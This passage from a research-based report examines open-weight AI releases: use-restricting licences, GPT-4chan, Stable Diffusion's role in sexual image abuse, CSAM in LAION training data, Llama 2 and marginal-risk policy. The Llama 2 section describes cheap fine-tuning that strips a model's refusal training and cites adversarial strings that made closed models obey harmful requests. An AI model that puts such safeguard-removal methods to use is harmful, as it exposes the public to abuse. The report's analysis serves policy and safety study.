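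Outside pressure had a more visible effect. Google removed the project from its search results, GitHub required users to log in before they could see it, and Discord banned some members. A leader said the public statements were a response to this treatment, and he adopted a code of conduct partly because GitHub made it a condition for lifting the login requirement. The companies had influence because the project needed their services, but they used it unevenly. The leaders said a rival project that linked directly to a pornographic site for technical support had apparently not faced the same restrictions.

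### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Other builders did question Freedom 0. In 2022 the BigScience research collaboration released the weights of BLOOM, a multilingual language model, under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which restricts how people may use a model. The developers of Stable Diffusion also released its weights under a RAIL that year. These restrictions conflict with the usual meaning of open source. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires that people can use a system for any purpose without asking permission.

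BLOOM's licence forbids using the model to break the law, harass people, generate or spread verifiably false information, or predict whether someone will commit a crime (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*). It belongs to the OpenRAIL family of licences, under which a user who does something forbidden, or lets a third party under their control do it, loses permission to use the model (Gorwa and Veale, 2023, *Moderating model marketplaces*).

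The terms are meant to apply to everyone who later uses the model or a variant of it. If a programmer fine-tunes BLOOM to summarise news and uploads the variant, a company that builds an app with it can choose another licence for its own code, but must include the original restrictions so that they bind the model's next users. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that licences written for AI models commonly require this.

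If someone breaks the terms, the developer can take legal action or ask a host to remove the offending copy. A host can also act on its own. Hugging Face's rules, for example, prohibit content that violates an applicable licence. A woman harassed by someone using the model is not a party to the licence, so she would generally have to rely on other laws.

Even the developer's legal basis for enforcing the licence is uncertain. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out that weights may not qualify for copyright, which requires a human author. A developer could instead treat the terms as a contract, but US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that users could find only by following a link. Hugging Face lets developers make users accept a licence and supply contact details before downloading.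 This strengthens the contract, but Gorwa and Veale note that the site does not verify the details, so the step may be little more than "friction theatre".

A developer also has to discover the violation, but it cannot see what people do with a downloaded model. Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms effectively unenforceable for open weights.

The licences spread anyway. McDuff and colleagues found that RAILs covered 1% of the models with a stated licence on Hugging Face in September 2022 and 24%, or 41,700 models, in January 2024. Image generators were the most common type of model under RAILs, which the researchers attribute to Stable Diffusion's use of such a licence. Many people who published variants of existing models may have kept the terms they received, so the growth doesn't necessarily mean that thousands of developers independently decided to restrict harmful uses.

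Later counts are hard to compare. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 12.1%, while Jewitt and colleagues, using their own categories, classed 19% of licensed models as having an AI-specific licence in April 2025. Some developers also switched between types of licence. Stable Diffusion's developers moved to an open-source licence and then back to a RAIL, and the Chinese company DeepSeek restricted uses of its V3 model but released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. Chae and colleagues found that by January 2026 only 106 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face referred to a use policy in their documentation.

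Jewitt and colleagues tested whether licence terms carry over when models are reused. They searched GitHub for projects whose code runs popular models from Hugging Face, found about 136,000, and compared each project's licence with the model's. Projects using a model with an AI-specific licence kept a licence of that type in only 0.4% of cases. Across all kinds of licence, 35.5% of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Most of these applications are presumably harmless, so the figures do not measure misuse, but they mean that someone who builds on the application may never learn which uses the model's developer had forbidden.

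It is not known whether the licences have prevented any forbidden uses. McDuff and colleagues, who favour them, wrote in 2025 that tools for tracking adherence were "severely lacking", because a program can detect that code uses a model but cannot easily detect the purpose. Courts had not tested the clauses either.

Gorwa and Veale did find a case of a host enforcing a licence, though not a RAIL. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let users make China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing whatever they wanted. Its staff cited the licence of the underlying software, which prohibited religious and political activities. Hugging Face later said that the rights holder had asked for the removal, and it remains unclear whether officials were behind the request. The restriction also applied to a variant of the software, and a host acted on it, but this suppressed possible satire. A licence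 prohibits whatever its author considers misuse, so a host that enforces every licence also enforces those judgments.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, announced that he had fine-tuned GPT-J on a published collection of more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism and extremism. He had then let a chatbot built on the new model, GPT-4chan, post anonymously on the same board more than 30,000 times before he shut it down. Kilcher called it a prank and uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with a click or try it on the site.

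A graduate student who tried the model four times with harmless tweets reported that one reply was a racial slur and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Gorwa and Veale report that several prominent researchers condemned the project. The researchers argued that the model had caused harm or was very likely to, that letting it interact with 4chan's users was unethical, and that Kilcher had deliberately sought the controversy.

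Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he did not support the experiment, but he was willing to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let people use it without technical skill. Staff eventually blocked access completely. That August the company published a broader content policy, which left the rules for models to public discussion. In June 2023 it adopted a list of restricted content that covered models.

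In this case, peers objected and a host acted within days, without a court or a new law. Kilcher was unusually exposed to his critics' disapproval because he worked under his own name and in the same field. Even so, the expectation that researchers should not do this had failed to stop him beforehand, and the download stayed available until Hugging Face decided to cut it off.

The block removed the most convenient source of the model and kept later visitors from trying it casually. But it came after the 30,000 posts, and people who had already downloaded the file could keep using it. GPT-J and the 4chan posts used to fine-tune it were also still public, so someone who knew how to fine-tune a model could make another version. The block also took access away from researchers studying how to detect hate speech.

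The amount of abuse the block prevented is unknown and probably depended on how many people wanted the model. An earlier case suggests that removed software stays available if people still want it. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, withdrew it after a public outcry. Others reconstructed it and put copies on GitHub. GitHub removed them, but Gorwa and Veale still found several copies there in autumn 2023.

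## Stable Diffusion and sexual image abuse, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 OpenAI and the startup Stability AI each released a model that could turn a written description into a realistic picture. OpenAI offered DALL-E 2 only through its own service, while Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. Within months people were using variants of Stable Diffusion to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), here mostly AI-generated sexual images of real people. Investigators have documented this misuse better than most other kinds, though they have mainly counted images, reports and website visitors, not victims.

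### Two ways to release an image generator

Both are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to captioned pictures and the model learns to remove it step by step. To make a picture from a description, the model starts with noise and removes it until a matching picture appears. The model can combine things it has only seen separately, but it does poorly with things missing from its training pictures, so the choice of those pictures can act as a safeguard.

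Before training DALL-E 2, OpenAI built classifiers, programs that sort images into categories, to find sexual and violent pictures among hundreds of millions of images. It set them to miss as few as possible, and they removed about 5% of the data, most of it harmless. OpenAI accepted this because it could always train a model on more data later, but would struggle to remove what the model had already learned. To test the method, it trained two copies of an earlier image model, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and the filtered copy generally produced less explicit pictures. The filter also removed more pictures of women than of men. The filtered copy produced almost only men for the prompt "a ceo" until OpenAI gave the remaining pictures different weights in training.

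The service also had filters on prompts and uploaded pictures, measures against realistic faces of real people, and automated and human monitoring, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page. OpenAI admitted a small group of trusted users in April 2022 and widened access gradually. By 18 May, users had made over 3 million images. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations, which works out at no more than 15 in every 100,000 images, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible. The general public would probably have broken the rules more often than these selected users, and the figure excludes any violations the systems missed.

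Stability AI also staged its release, but only briefly. In August 2022 it gave the model to just over a thousand researchers, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Somebody leaked it, and 4chan users were making nude pictures of celebrities before the public release, ActuIA reported. Stability AI made the weights available for anyone to download on 22 August, about two weeks after the researchers got access.

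| Safeguard | DALL-E 2 | First versions of Stable Diffusion | Effect on someone who had downloaded Stable Diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules of use | Content policy, backed by closing accounts | Licence forbidding illegal uses and harm to minors | Stability AI could not see who broke the rules |
| Filter on finished pictures | On OpenAI's servers | Supplied with the model | Users could switch it off |
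| Checks on prompts | On OpenAI's servers | On Stability AI's own platform | None |
| Training data | Without the most explicit pictures | With many explicit pictures | The model could already produce nudity |

In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI told users that they could easily adjust the content filter's settings and that they were responsible for using the model ethically and legally. The company had tested the model with users beforehand, but Kamachee and colleagues found no report that it had tried to make the model produce NCII. So nothing that came with the download hindered a user who wanted to ignore the rules. If OpenAI had published DALL-E 2's weights, the effect of filtering its training data would have remained, at least until someone fine-tuned the model on explicit images.

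### From a general model to pictures of one person

People could make sexual fakes long before 2022, with photo-editing software or programs such as DeepNude, but they needed skill or had to accept poor results. Stable Diffusion produced realistic pictures, though at first the real people it could depict were mostly celebrities. That changed in September 2022 with DreamBooth, a technique for training an image model to depict a particular person or object from three to five photographs. DreamBooth had many innocent uses, such as putting a family dog into a comic strip, but it also let abusers target someone using a few photographs from a social media account or a school yearbook.

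Other volunteers fine-tuned the model on pornography and wrote interfaces that let people use it without typing commands. Much of this work spread as small add-ons called LoRAs. Civitai, the most popular host for such variants, said that people trained 446,000 LoRAs on its site in 2024. That number covers every purpose, from drawing styles to pornography.

Kamachee and colleagues describe the result as a supply chain. A developer publishes a general model, and a host stores it. Modifiers download it, change it and upload the variants, which other modifiers can change again. Some people run a variant on their own computers. Many more use a "nudifying" app, whose operator runs a model for them. These customers only have to upload a picture of someone wearing clothes, and may never have heard of Stable Diffusion. The generated pictures spread through social media, chat groups and pornography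 sites.

The work in this chain is divided among several people, so a teenager can humiliate a classmate without any technical knowledge, and the person who understands fine-tuning may never meet a victim. EleutherAI's case for release depended on people without such knowledge doing little of the harm. Builders could intervene among the developers of capable image models and the large hosts, since there are few of either but very many users.

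Controlled services obstructed some offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that finds CSAM and seeks its removal, monitors forums on the dark web. Its report *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) records complaints from forum users that online generators had blocked their prompts. Other users advised them to run an open model at home, where no company could see their requests. Kamachee and colleagues likewise knew of no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 to make NCII on a large scale, although researchers had got some sexual content past its filters.

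A closed model still needs working controls. In late December 2025, users of Grok, a closed model, created as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour with its picture-editing feature.

### What investigators counted

The IWF studied the same dark web forum twice. In September 2023, it found 20,254 AI-generated images that users had posted there within a month. Analysts set aside those that were clearly legal, assessed the other 11,108, and judged 2,978 to be criminal under UK law. For the IWF's *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024), they returned for 30 days in March and April 2024. They found 13,906 images, assessed every one after removing duplicates, and judged 3,512 to be criminal.

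Users posted about a third fewer AI images, but 18% more criminal ones. Among the realistic criminal images, the share in the most severe legal category rose from 22% to 32%. The IWF attributed this rise to better tools and more practised users. By its count, 90% of the images assessed in 2024 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs, up from 82%.

These studies cover one forum, whose users prefer pictures of girls and less extreme material. A few regular posters supplied large batches in both periods, so a single prolific offender joining or leaving could account for much of the change in the totals. The studies are stronger evidence of what offenders could make than of how many offenders there were.

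They also give unusually direct evidence about open models. Image files sometimes carry a record of the software and model that made them, and 1,675 of the 12,148 distinct images from 2024 still had useful details in that record. The IWF could identify the main model behind 1,290 of them. At least 70% of those 1,290 were made with models that anyone could download from ordinary public sites. Offenders may have fine-tuned the models behind the rest on CSAM. Most offenders strip out these records, so the usable ones probably came from only a few people, but they are consistent with what forum users recommended to one another.

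Some add-ons targeted real children. The IWF found one page with links to models of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse, including a girl whom police had rescued years earlier. Offenders could use the model of her to make new pictures indefinitely. Pictures of children who do not exist can also do harm, because investigators may spend time trying to find and rescue them.

On the wider internet the numbers were small but growing. AI content of any kind appeared in 0.06% of the reports the IWF's hotline handled in 2023. Between April 2023 and March 2024 the hotline found AI-generated content in 375 reports, most from the public, and confirmed criminal AI images in 70 of them. The IWF concluded in July 2024 that growth had so far been gradual rather than exponential. Its *Public exposure to ‘chilling’ AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases* counts 74 reports with confirmed criminal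 AI images from April to September 2024, all but one on the open web.

American figures rose much more steeply. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child exploitation from companies and the public. Its reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. But Kamachee and colleagues note that this category includes other forms of exploitation besides generated images, such as guides to grooming children and the use of nudifying apps. Some of the increase could also come from companies looking harder or labelling reports differently. The 2023 figure was about 0.01% of the more than 36 million reports that year, so the rise began from a very low base.

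The best-known figure for adult victims comes from Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. It found that 34 providers of synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, and that spam advertising such services had grown by more than 2,000% since the start of the year. These figures show demand and aggressive marketing, but not how many visitors made a picture, how many people they depicted, or which models the sites ran.

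None of these counts shows how much abuse would have happened if Stability AI had kept its weights private. Someone else might have published a similar model, and some offenders would have used older tools. But the evidence of marginal risk is much better than it was for GPT-2. Investigators found offenders using public models to do things that older tools did badly, and explaining to each other why controlled services would not meet their needs.

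### Abuse images in the training data

In December 2023, Stanford University's Internet Observatory reported that Stable Diffusion's training data contained CSAM. Stability AI had trained the model on parts of LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image links and their captions. The German non-profit LAION had compiled the list from an automated web crawl. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, aimed to measure how much known and new abuse material the dataset held.

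David Thiel could not look through LAION's dataset for child sexual abuse images directly, because searching for such images is illegal. As he explained to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, his team began with the links that LAION's software had rated most likely to be sexual. The team sent these links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. The team then used the confirmed images to find similar entries in the dataset, again without viewing them, and ran those through PhotoDNA. It also used a classifier made by Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, to look for abuse images that were not yet in any database, and found some more with a list of exact fingerprints from NCMEC.

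404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the search found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. The real number was almost certainly higher, since about 30% of the links the team tried were already dead. Thiel guessed that the dataset had held two to five times as many images as he found.

Even so, the 3,226 links were roughly one in 1.8 million. According to the Stanford report, the images probably had some influence, especially where the same victim appeared repeatedly, but a model that has learned about children and about adult sexual activity can combine the two. Deleting every known abuse image from the training data would therefore not have made Stable Diffusion safe. Stability AI could have reduced the danger more by leaving out all pornography or all pictures of children.

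Stability AI said it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). The Stanford team examined the dataset, not the exact subset Stability AI used, so its count does not directly refute the company's claim. But Thiel told Hendrix that the first models were trained on a broad cross-section that included the material LAION had marked as unsafe, and most of the CSAM was in that material.

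LAION had tried to exclude such images with software that relied partly on keywords. Some of the keywords were badly chosen, such as "underaged", a legal term that an image model is unlikely to have learned. Thiel said that a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION remove all the known images while it was assembling the list. This precaution was already available and did not depend on whether any model was released.

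Thiel could do this work only because LAION had published its data, as supporters of openness can fairly point out. He suspected that closed models had similar problems that outsiders could not check. But he needed the dataset and existing databases of abuse images, not Stable Diffusion's weights. The case is a stronger argument for opening training data to auditors than for releasing a model.

### What the builders changed

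LAION took its datasets offline within days. Cleaning them was awkward because a public list of the deleted links would have served as a directory of abuse images. Taking the datasets down made it harder to train new models on them, although research groups kept their copies. It did not affect existing models, which Thiel thought caused most of the harm.

Stability AI had already filtered its own training data a year earlier, using LAION's software to remove adult pictures before it released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. The new model had open weights, like its predecessor. Many users complained that it was poor at nudity, celebrities and the styles of particular artists, and one called it "heavily censored". An offender on a forum that the IWF monitored made the same complaint about sexual images, including those of children. This is fairly good evidence that the filter worked,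 since he had a strong motive to find a way around it.

Kamachee and colleagues tried to measure the effect by counting variants on Civitai. They found 37,075 with a sexual-content tag for the first generation of Stable Diffusion, 186 for the second, and 19,015 for SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023. The researchers infer that the company resumed training on sexual images after the complaints, though the company did not address this in its technical report.

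The drop from 37,075 sexual variants to 186 overstates the effect of filtering. For every 100 ordinary variants, the first generation had 49 sexual ones, the second had 20, and SDXL had 69. These ratios imply that the second generation had only about 930 ordinary variants, compared with some 76,000 for the first. People had largely abandoned it for every purpose, perhaps because of the filter, or perhaps, as Kamachee and colleagues allow, because they disliked other changes. The fall in the ratio, by a little more than half, is a better guide to the effect of filtering, though it is still only a correlation.

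Less abuse of one version did not necessarily mean less abuse overall. The first generation was still available and did what these users wanted, so they stayed with it. In spring 2024 the IWF examined variants, apparently trained on CSAM, that people were sharing on the dark web forum it studied. About 35% were for a newer base model and the rest for older ones. If the first Stable Diffusion had been trained on filtered data, offenders would have had no equally convenient version to go back to, at least until somebody fine-tuned or trained one.

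The Stanford report recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a version from the unfiltered first generation, unless someone had added safety measures. Thiel estimated that thousands of these models existed. On 29 December 2023, nine days after the report came out, he knew of no host that had taken any down. He also said that in the previous couple of months he had seen at least five cases in which people had apparently used models derived from Stable Diffusion to make explicit pictures of schoolchildren.

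In 2024 Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that works on responsible technology, organised a broader set of voluntary commitments called Safety by Design. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) names Civitai, Hugging Face and Stability AI among the companies involved. It sets out separate precautions for developing, deploying and maintaining a model, and includes forms for assessing a model's safety and documenting its risks to children. By July, according to the IWF, the major AI developers had all committed to the principles. Stability AI had also become the first AI company to join the IWF.

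The commitments included both developers and hosts, who control things that misusers need, so they were better placed to curb misuse than a licence that restrains only people willing to follow it. But they came almost two years after Stable Diffusion, and none of the counts from 2024 isolates their effect. Reports of abuse kept rising that year, but this does not show that the commitments failed, because they could not affect models already on people's computers. Civitai's conduct is more discouraging, because the site banned models of real people's likenesses only in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies.

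## Language-model weights spread and marginal risk is defined, 2023 to 2024

In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later somebody leaked them. That July Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Until then people had argued mostly about whether the weights of strong language models would spread. Once they had, the argument turned to how much harm each further release would add and what to do about it.

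### A leak and a deliberate release

In 2019, the Grover team shared its largest model with approved researchers, much as Meta later did with LLaMA. This arrangement works only while every recipient keeps the weights private. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) expected frequent leaks, because a model's weights are usually smaller than 256 gigabytes and people can pass them on without leaving a trace.

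With Llama 2, Meta relied on a licence instead of an approval process. The licence barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model commercially, and barred everyone from using its output to train other large language models. The Open Source Initiative said it was misleading for Meta to call the model open source. The limits on commercial use and training protected Meta from competitors more than they protected the public from misuse. Meta's licences also prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used its models for Chinese military purposes.

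Meta also trained Llama 2's chat version to refuse harmful requests, using three methods described in *Llama 2* (2023). Staff wrote hostile requests with safe answers for the model to imitate. A second model scored answers for safety, and Meta used the scores in further training. Finally, Meta generated answers using prompts that reminded the model it was a safe and responsible assistant, then trained it to give the same answers without the reminder.

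In October 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had undone the safety training for less than $200. Their variant of the largest model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests and kept its general abilities. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 had cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, so training it cost more than 8,000 times as much as removing its refusals.

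Customers can also fine-tune away a closed model's refusals, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that removing refusals is far cheaper, and permanent, when the weights are public. Researchers have since tried to make weights that resist such tampering, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists this as a goal.

Refusals therefore stopped only people who used the model as Meta supplied it. However, Lermen and colleagues measured whether the model would comply with dangerous requests, not whether its answers would help anyone do harm. Such answers add little danger if they are wrong or already easy to find with a web search.

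### Doubts about the advantage to defenders

Seger and colleagues, many of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, accepted that open release had done more good than harm so far, but they worried about models that would match or outperform people at a broad range of mental tasks. Such a model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and they thought it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to do so.

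They adopted Shevlane and Dafoe's view that publication probably favours attackers more in AI than in ordinary software, and added reasons why flaws in a model are hard to repair. Researchers understand too little about how large models work inside to trace many failures to their source. A language model's output also varies between runs, so it is hard to rule out every bad answer.

Users may not want to install a model's safety update either, as Stable Diffusion had shown, because it often removes something the model could do. Ordinary software updates usually protect the person who installs them.

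Releasing one model's weights can also make other models easier to attack. Seger and colleagues cite researchers who used Llama 2 and another open model to find strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This is evidence both for and against open release, since the research produced attacks on closed models, but the companies also learned of a weakness that attackers might otherwise have found first.

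Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that some highly capable models would be too risky to open, at least at first. They proposed other ways to get the benefits of openness, including staged release, rewards for people who report safety problems, and access for chosen auditors through a research service or a restricted download. The LLaMA leak is a good reason to doubt that such a download would stay restricted.

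### Marginal risk in six steps

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked what evidence there was that open models had made anything worse. Most of them were academics, but the group included people from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all publish or host open models. They defined marginal risk as the added risk of deliberate misuse from open models, compared with both closed models and older technology such as web search.

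The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. One team had shown that an open language model could give accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic. Kapoor and colleagues replied that the same information was on the internet, and cited two studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to it. They added that information might not be the main obstacle to an attack with such pathogens.

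They assessed seven studies, each on a different misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four of the six, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, contained no evidence of marginal risk. They also found that the cyberattack study, by Seger and colleagues, did not describe the existing level of risk.

Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot establish by itself whether open models have increased harm. Seger and colleagues were mainly warning about models that did not exist yet, so nobody could have supplied the missing evidence. The two groups disagreed less about the facts of 2023 than about who should have to prove their case before an irreversible release.

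The framework has six steps. Kapoor and colleagues applied them to the use of AI to find flaws in software automatically:

| Step | What the analyst asks | Their answer in February 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Lone hackers, small groups or states would look for flaws to exploit |
| Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Attackers already had automated tools, some of them free, and needed only one usable flaw |
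| Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Layers of protection, defenders' own searches, and rewards for reporting flaws |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What have open models added? | They knew of no attacker who had used one successfully for this |
| Ease of defence | Can defenders respond to the added risk? | Yes, partly by using language models to test and monitor software |
| Uncertainty | What does the conclusion depend on? | Defenders must keep better access to the best tools, and invest in using them |

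They concluded that the marginal risk was low and doubted that keeping such a model closed would help much. A company can monitor its customers' requests, but a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker.

They have little evidence on the fourth step, because an attacker who runs a model at home leaves no record with its developer. The sixth step matters more for later models. If attackers obtain a strong model before defenders have used one to repair their systems, or if defenders cannot afford to use it, the conclusion no longer follows.

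Kapoor and colleagues reached a very different conclusion when they applied the same steps to sexual images of real people. They judged the marginal risk considerable, because variants of open models made such pictures much easier to produce than photo-editing software did. They thought it was too late to stop general image models from spreading, since many could run on a phone or laptop, but they thought hosts could still act against variants made for this purpose.

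The framework does not determine whether a developer should release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that it does not weigh benefits against risks, account for the downsides of withholding a model, or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how a release can produce useful defences and still do harm overall. Suppose that without the release, criminals would attempt a type of fraud 1,000 times and succeed in 2% of attempts, or 20 times. The release makes the fraud easier, so they make 1,500 attempts and succeed in 3%. Defenders then use the model to build tools that cut the success rate by 40%, to 1.8%, which still leaves 27 successful frauds.

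- Without the release: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 harms
- With the release but no new tools: 1,500 × 0.03 = 45 harms
- With the release and the tools: 1,500 × 0.03 × (1 − 0.40) = 27 harms

The tools prevented 18 frauds, but there were still 7 more frauds than there would have been without the release, so supporters and critics can both cite accurate figures.

To break even, the tools must bring 45 harms back down to 20. If *c* is the cut in the success rate, then 45 × (1 − *c*) = 20, so *c* = 1 − 20/45, or about 56%.

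That is the average reduction across all targets, including people who never install the tools. If a tool stops 80% of attempts against those who use it, and criminals choose targets at random, about 70% of targets must use it to break even. The share would need to be higher if criminals seek out unprotected targets.

The break-even point also rises if defenders could have built some tools without the release. Suppose tools based on a closed model would have cut the original success rate by a quarter. Without the release, there would then have been 15 harms instead of 20, and the released model's tools would need to cut success by about 67% to break even.

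The hardest quantities to measure are how many attempts there would have been without the release and how often they would have succeeded, because nobody can observe this after the release. Attempts that involve an open model are also difficult to count, since people run the model privately and many failed attempts leave no trace. Defenders can test how well a tool works in a laboratory, but attackers may change their methods once they know about it.

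*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method in which analysts first estimate the risk without language models, using past frequencies, incident reports and expert judgment, and then estimate how much risk the models add. The method should work better for fraud, which leaves plenty of records, than for an engineered pandemic. It also measures the effect of language models in general, whereas a developer needs to know the effect of publishing one more model.

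The result should be a number of harms, not just a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

### Washington decides to wait

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) carried out the study and received 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) recommended that the government monitor these models but not restrict them for now. The agency said there was not enough evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

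NTIA strictly defined marginal risk by three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open models than for closed ones. It had to be greater than the risk from other technology, including smaller AI models. And it had to come from future releases, beyond what people could already do with public weights.

The agency thought few claims could pass all three tests on current evidence. It found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than information on the internet did. It called the added risk for cyberattacks unclear, and thought phishing and similar deception might be the main short-term problem.

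The executive order's definition covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA set the threshold at 10 billion. No open image generator was that large, so the best-documented misuse of open weights, sexual images of children and of real adults, fell outside the formal scope. NTIA discussed this misuse anyway and used it to show that a restriction based on size could miss serious harm.

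NTIA thought restrictions could make it harder for a criminal or a hostile state to adapt an advanced model. But they would also slow safety research, and investment and skilled people might move to countries with looser rules. If those countries kept publishing similar models, the danger would remain. Researchers would also lose the open models they needed to study to judge whether restrictions were justified.

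NTIA admitted that waiting for evidence before restricting a model could mean acting too late, because most research examined models that developers had already released. Mistral AI had made recall even harder by publishing a model through BitTorrent, which lets users pass files directly to one another, with no central host to take them down.

NTIA proposed testing the leading closed models as an early warning, since open models would probably have similar abilities within months or years. Officials would compare the results with thresholds set in advance and restrict access if necessary. This was a sensible way to reduce the timing problem, but the government did not yet have the staff or systems for it. NTIA said it lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

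President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), governments have acknowledged that restricting a release is one of the strongest safeguards, but there is still no clear procedure for deciding to restrict one. Monitoring can prevent harm only if someone has the authority to act on the findings.

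### Small increases and a rising total

Under NTIA's third condition, every model already released is part of the baseline, so a series of releases can more than double the harm without any one of them looking alarming. For example, if developers publish eight models in turn and each raises the number of harms by 10% over the one before, the number grows from 20 to about 43.

Critics often compare this to a frog that fails to notice slowly heating water. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against judging an open-weight release against earlier ones, which it calls "a slippery slope". NTIA had already recognized part of the problem when it wrote that the existence of unsafe models did not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

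Companies apply similar reasoning to their rivals. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the safety policies of thirteen AI companies and organisations in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. At least six, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. A company that reasons this way might weaken its safeguards after a rival released a similar model with weaker ones.

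OpenAI and Anthropic defend this by arguing that strict safeguards achieve little if an equally capable model without them is already available. This argument is reasonable for deliberate misuse, because a criminal can choose the less protected model. It is strongest when the other model has open weights, since outsiders can then check what it can do and how easily its refusals can be removed.

This argument is weaker for other harms. Williams and colleagues note that the damage from bad medical advice, for example, probably grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. Someone may also be able to do more with two models together than with either alone. And if companies set their safeguards by comparison with one another, one lightly protected release can lead several other developers to weaken their safeguards. An open release may therefore weaken norms even among developers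 who keep their weights private.

The general case for marginal risk still holds despite these objections. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that considering marginal risk helps keep restrictions in proportion to the danger. Otherwise, a government might ban a model for giving people information they could find in a library. But the report adds that companies or regulators must first decide how much total risk they will tolerate, and keep that level stable.

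Developers also need to say what they are comparing a model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes between two baselines, a world without modern AI and the riskiest models already available. It found that developers were inconsistent about which they used, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same problem.

In the example of eight releases, withholding only the last would have prevented about 4 of the 43 harms, which is what its developer would want to know. Comparing the total with the original 20 instead shows whether the whole series has added too many harms. A limit of 30 harms, if every developer respected it, would have ended the series after the fourth release. In November 2026, however, Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

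## Detectors and safety classifiers built on open models, 2023 to 2026

By 2023 there were enough open models for defenders to build protective tools with them. Some researchers used open language models to detect machine-written text. Others trained image detectors on pictures from thousands of open generators, or tried to put watermarks into a model's weights before release. Companies turned open language models into classifiers that screen what people ask a chatbot or post on a platform. If these tools work in practice and could not have been built without open weights, they are the most direct evidence that open weights help defenders.

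### A text detector made from two language models

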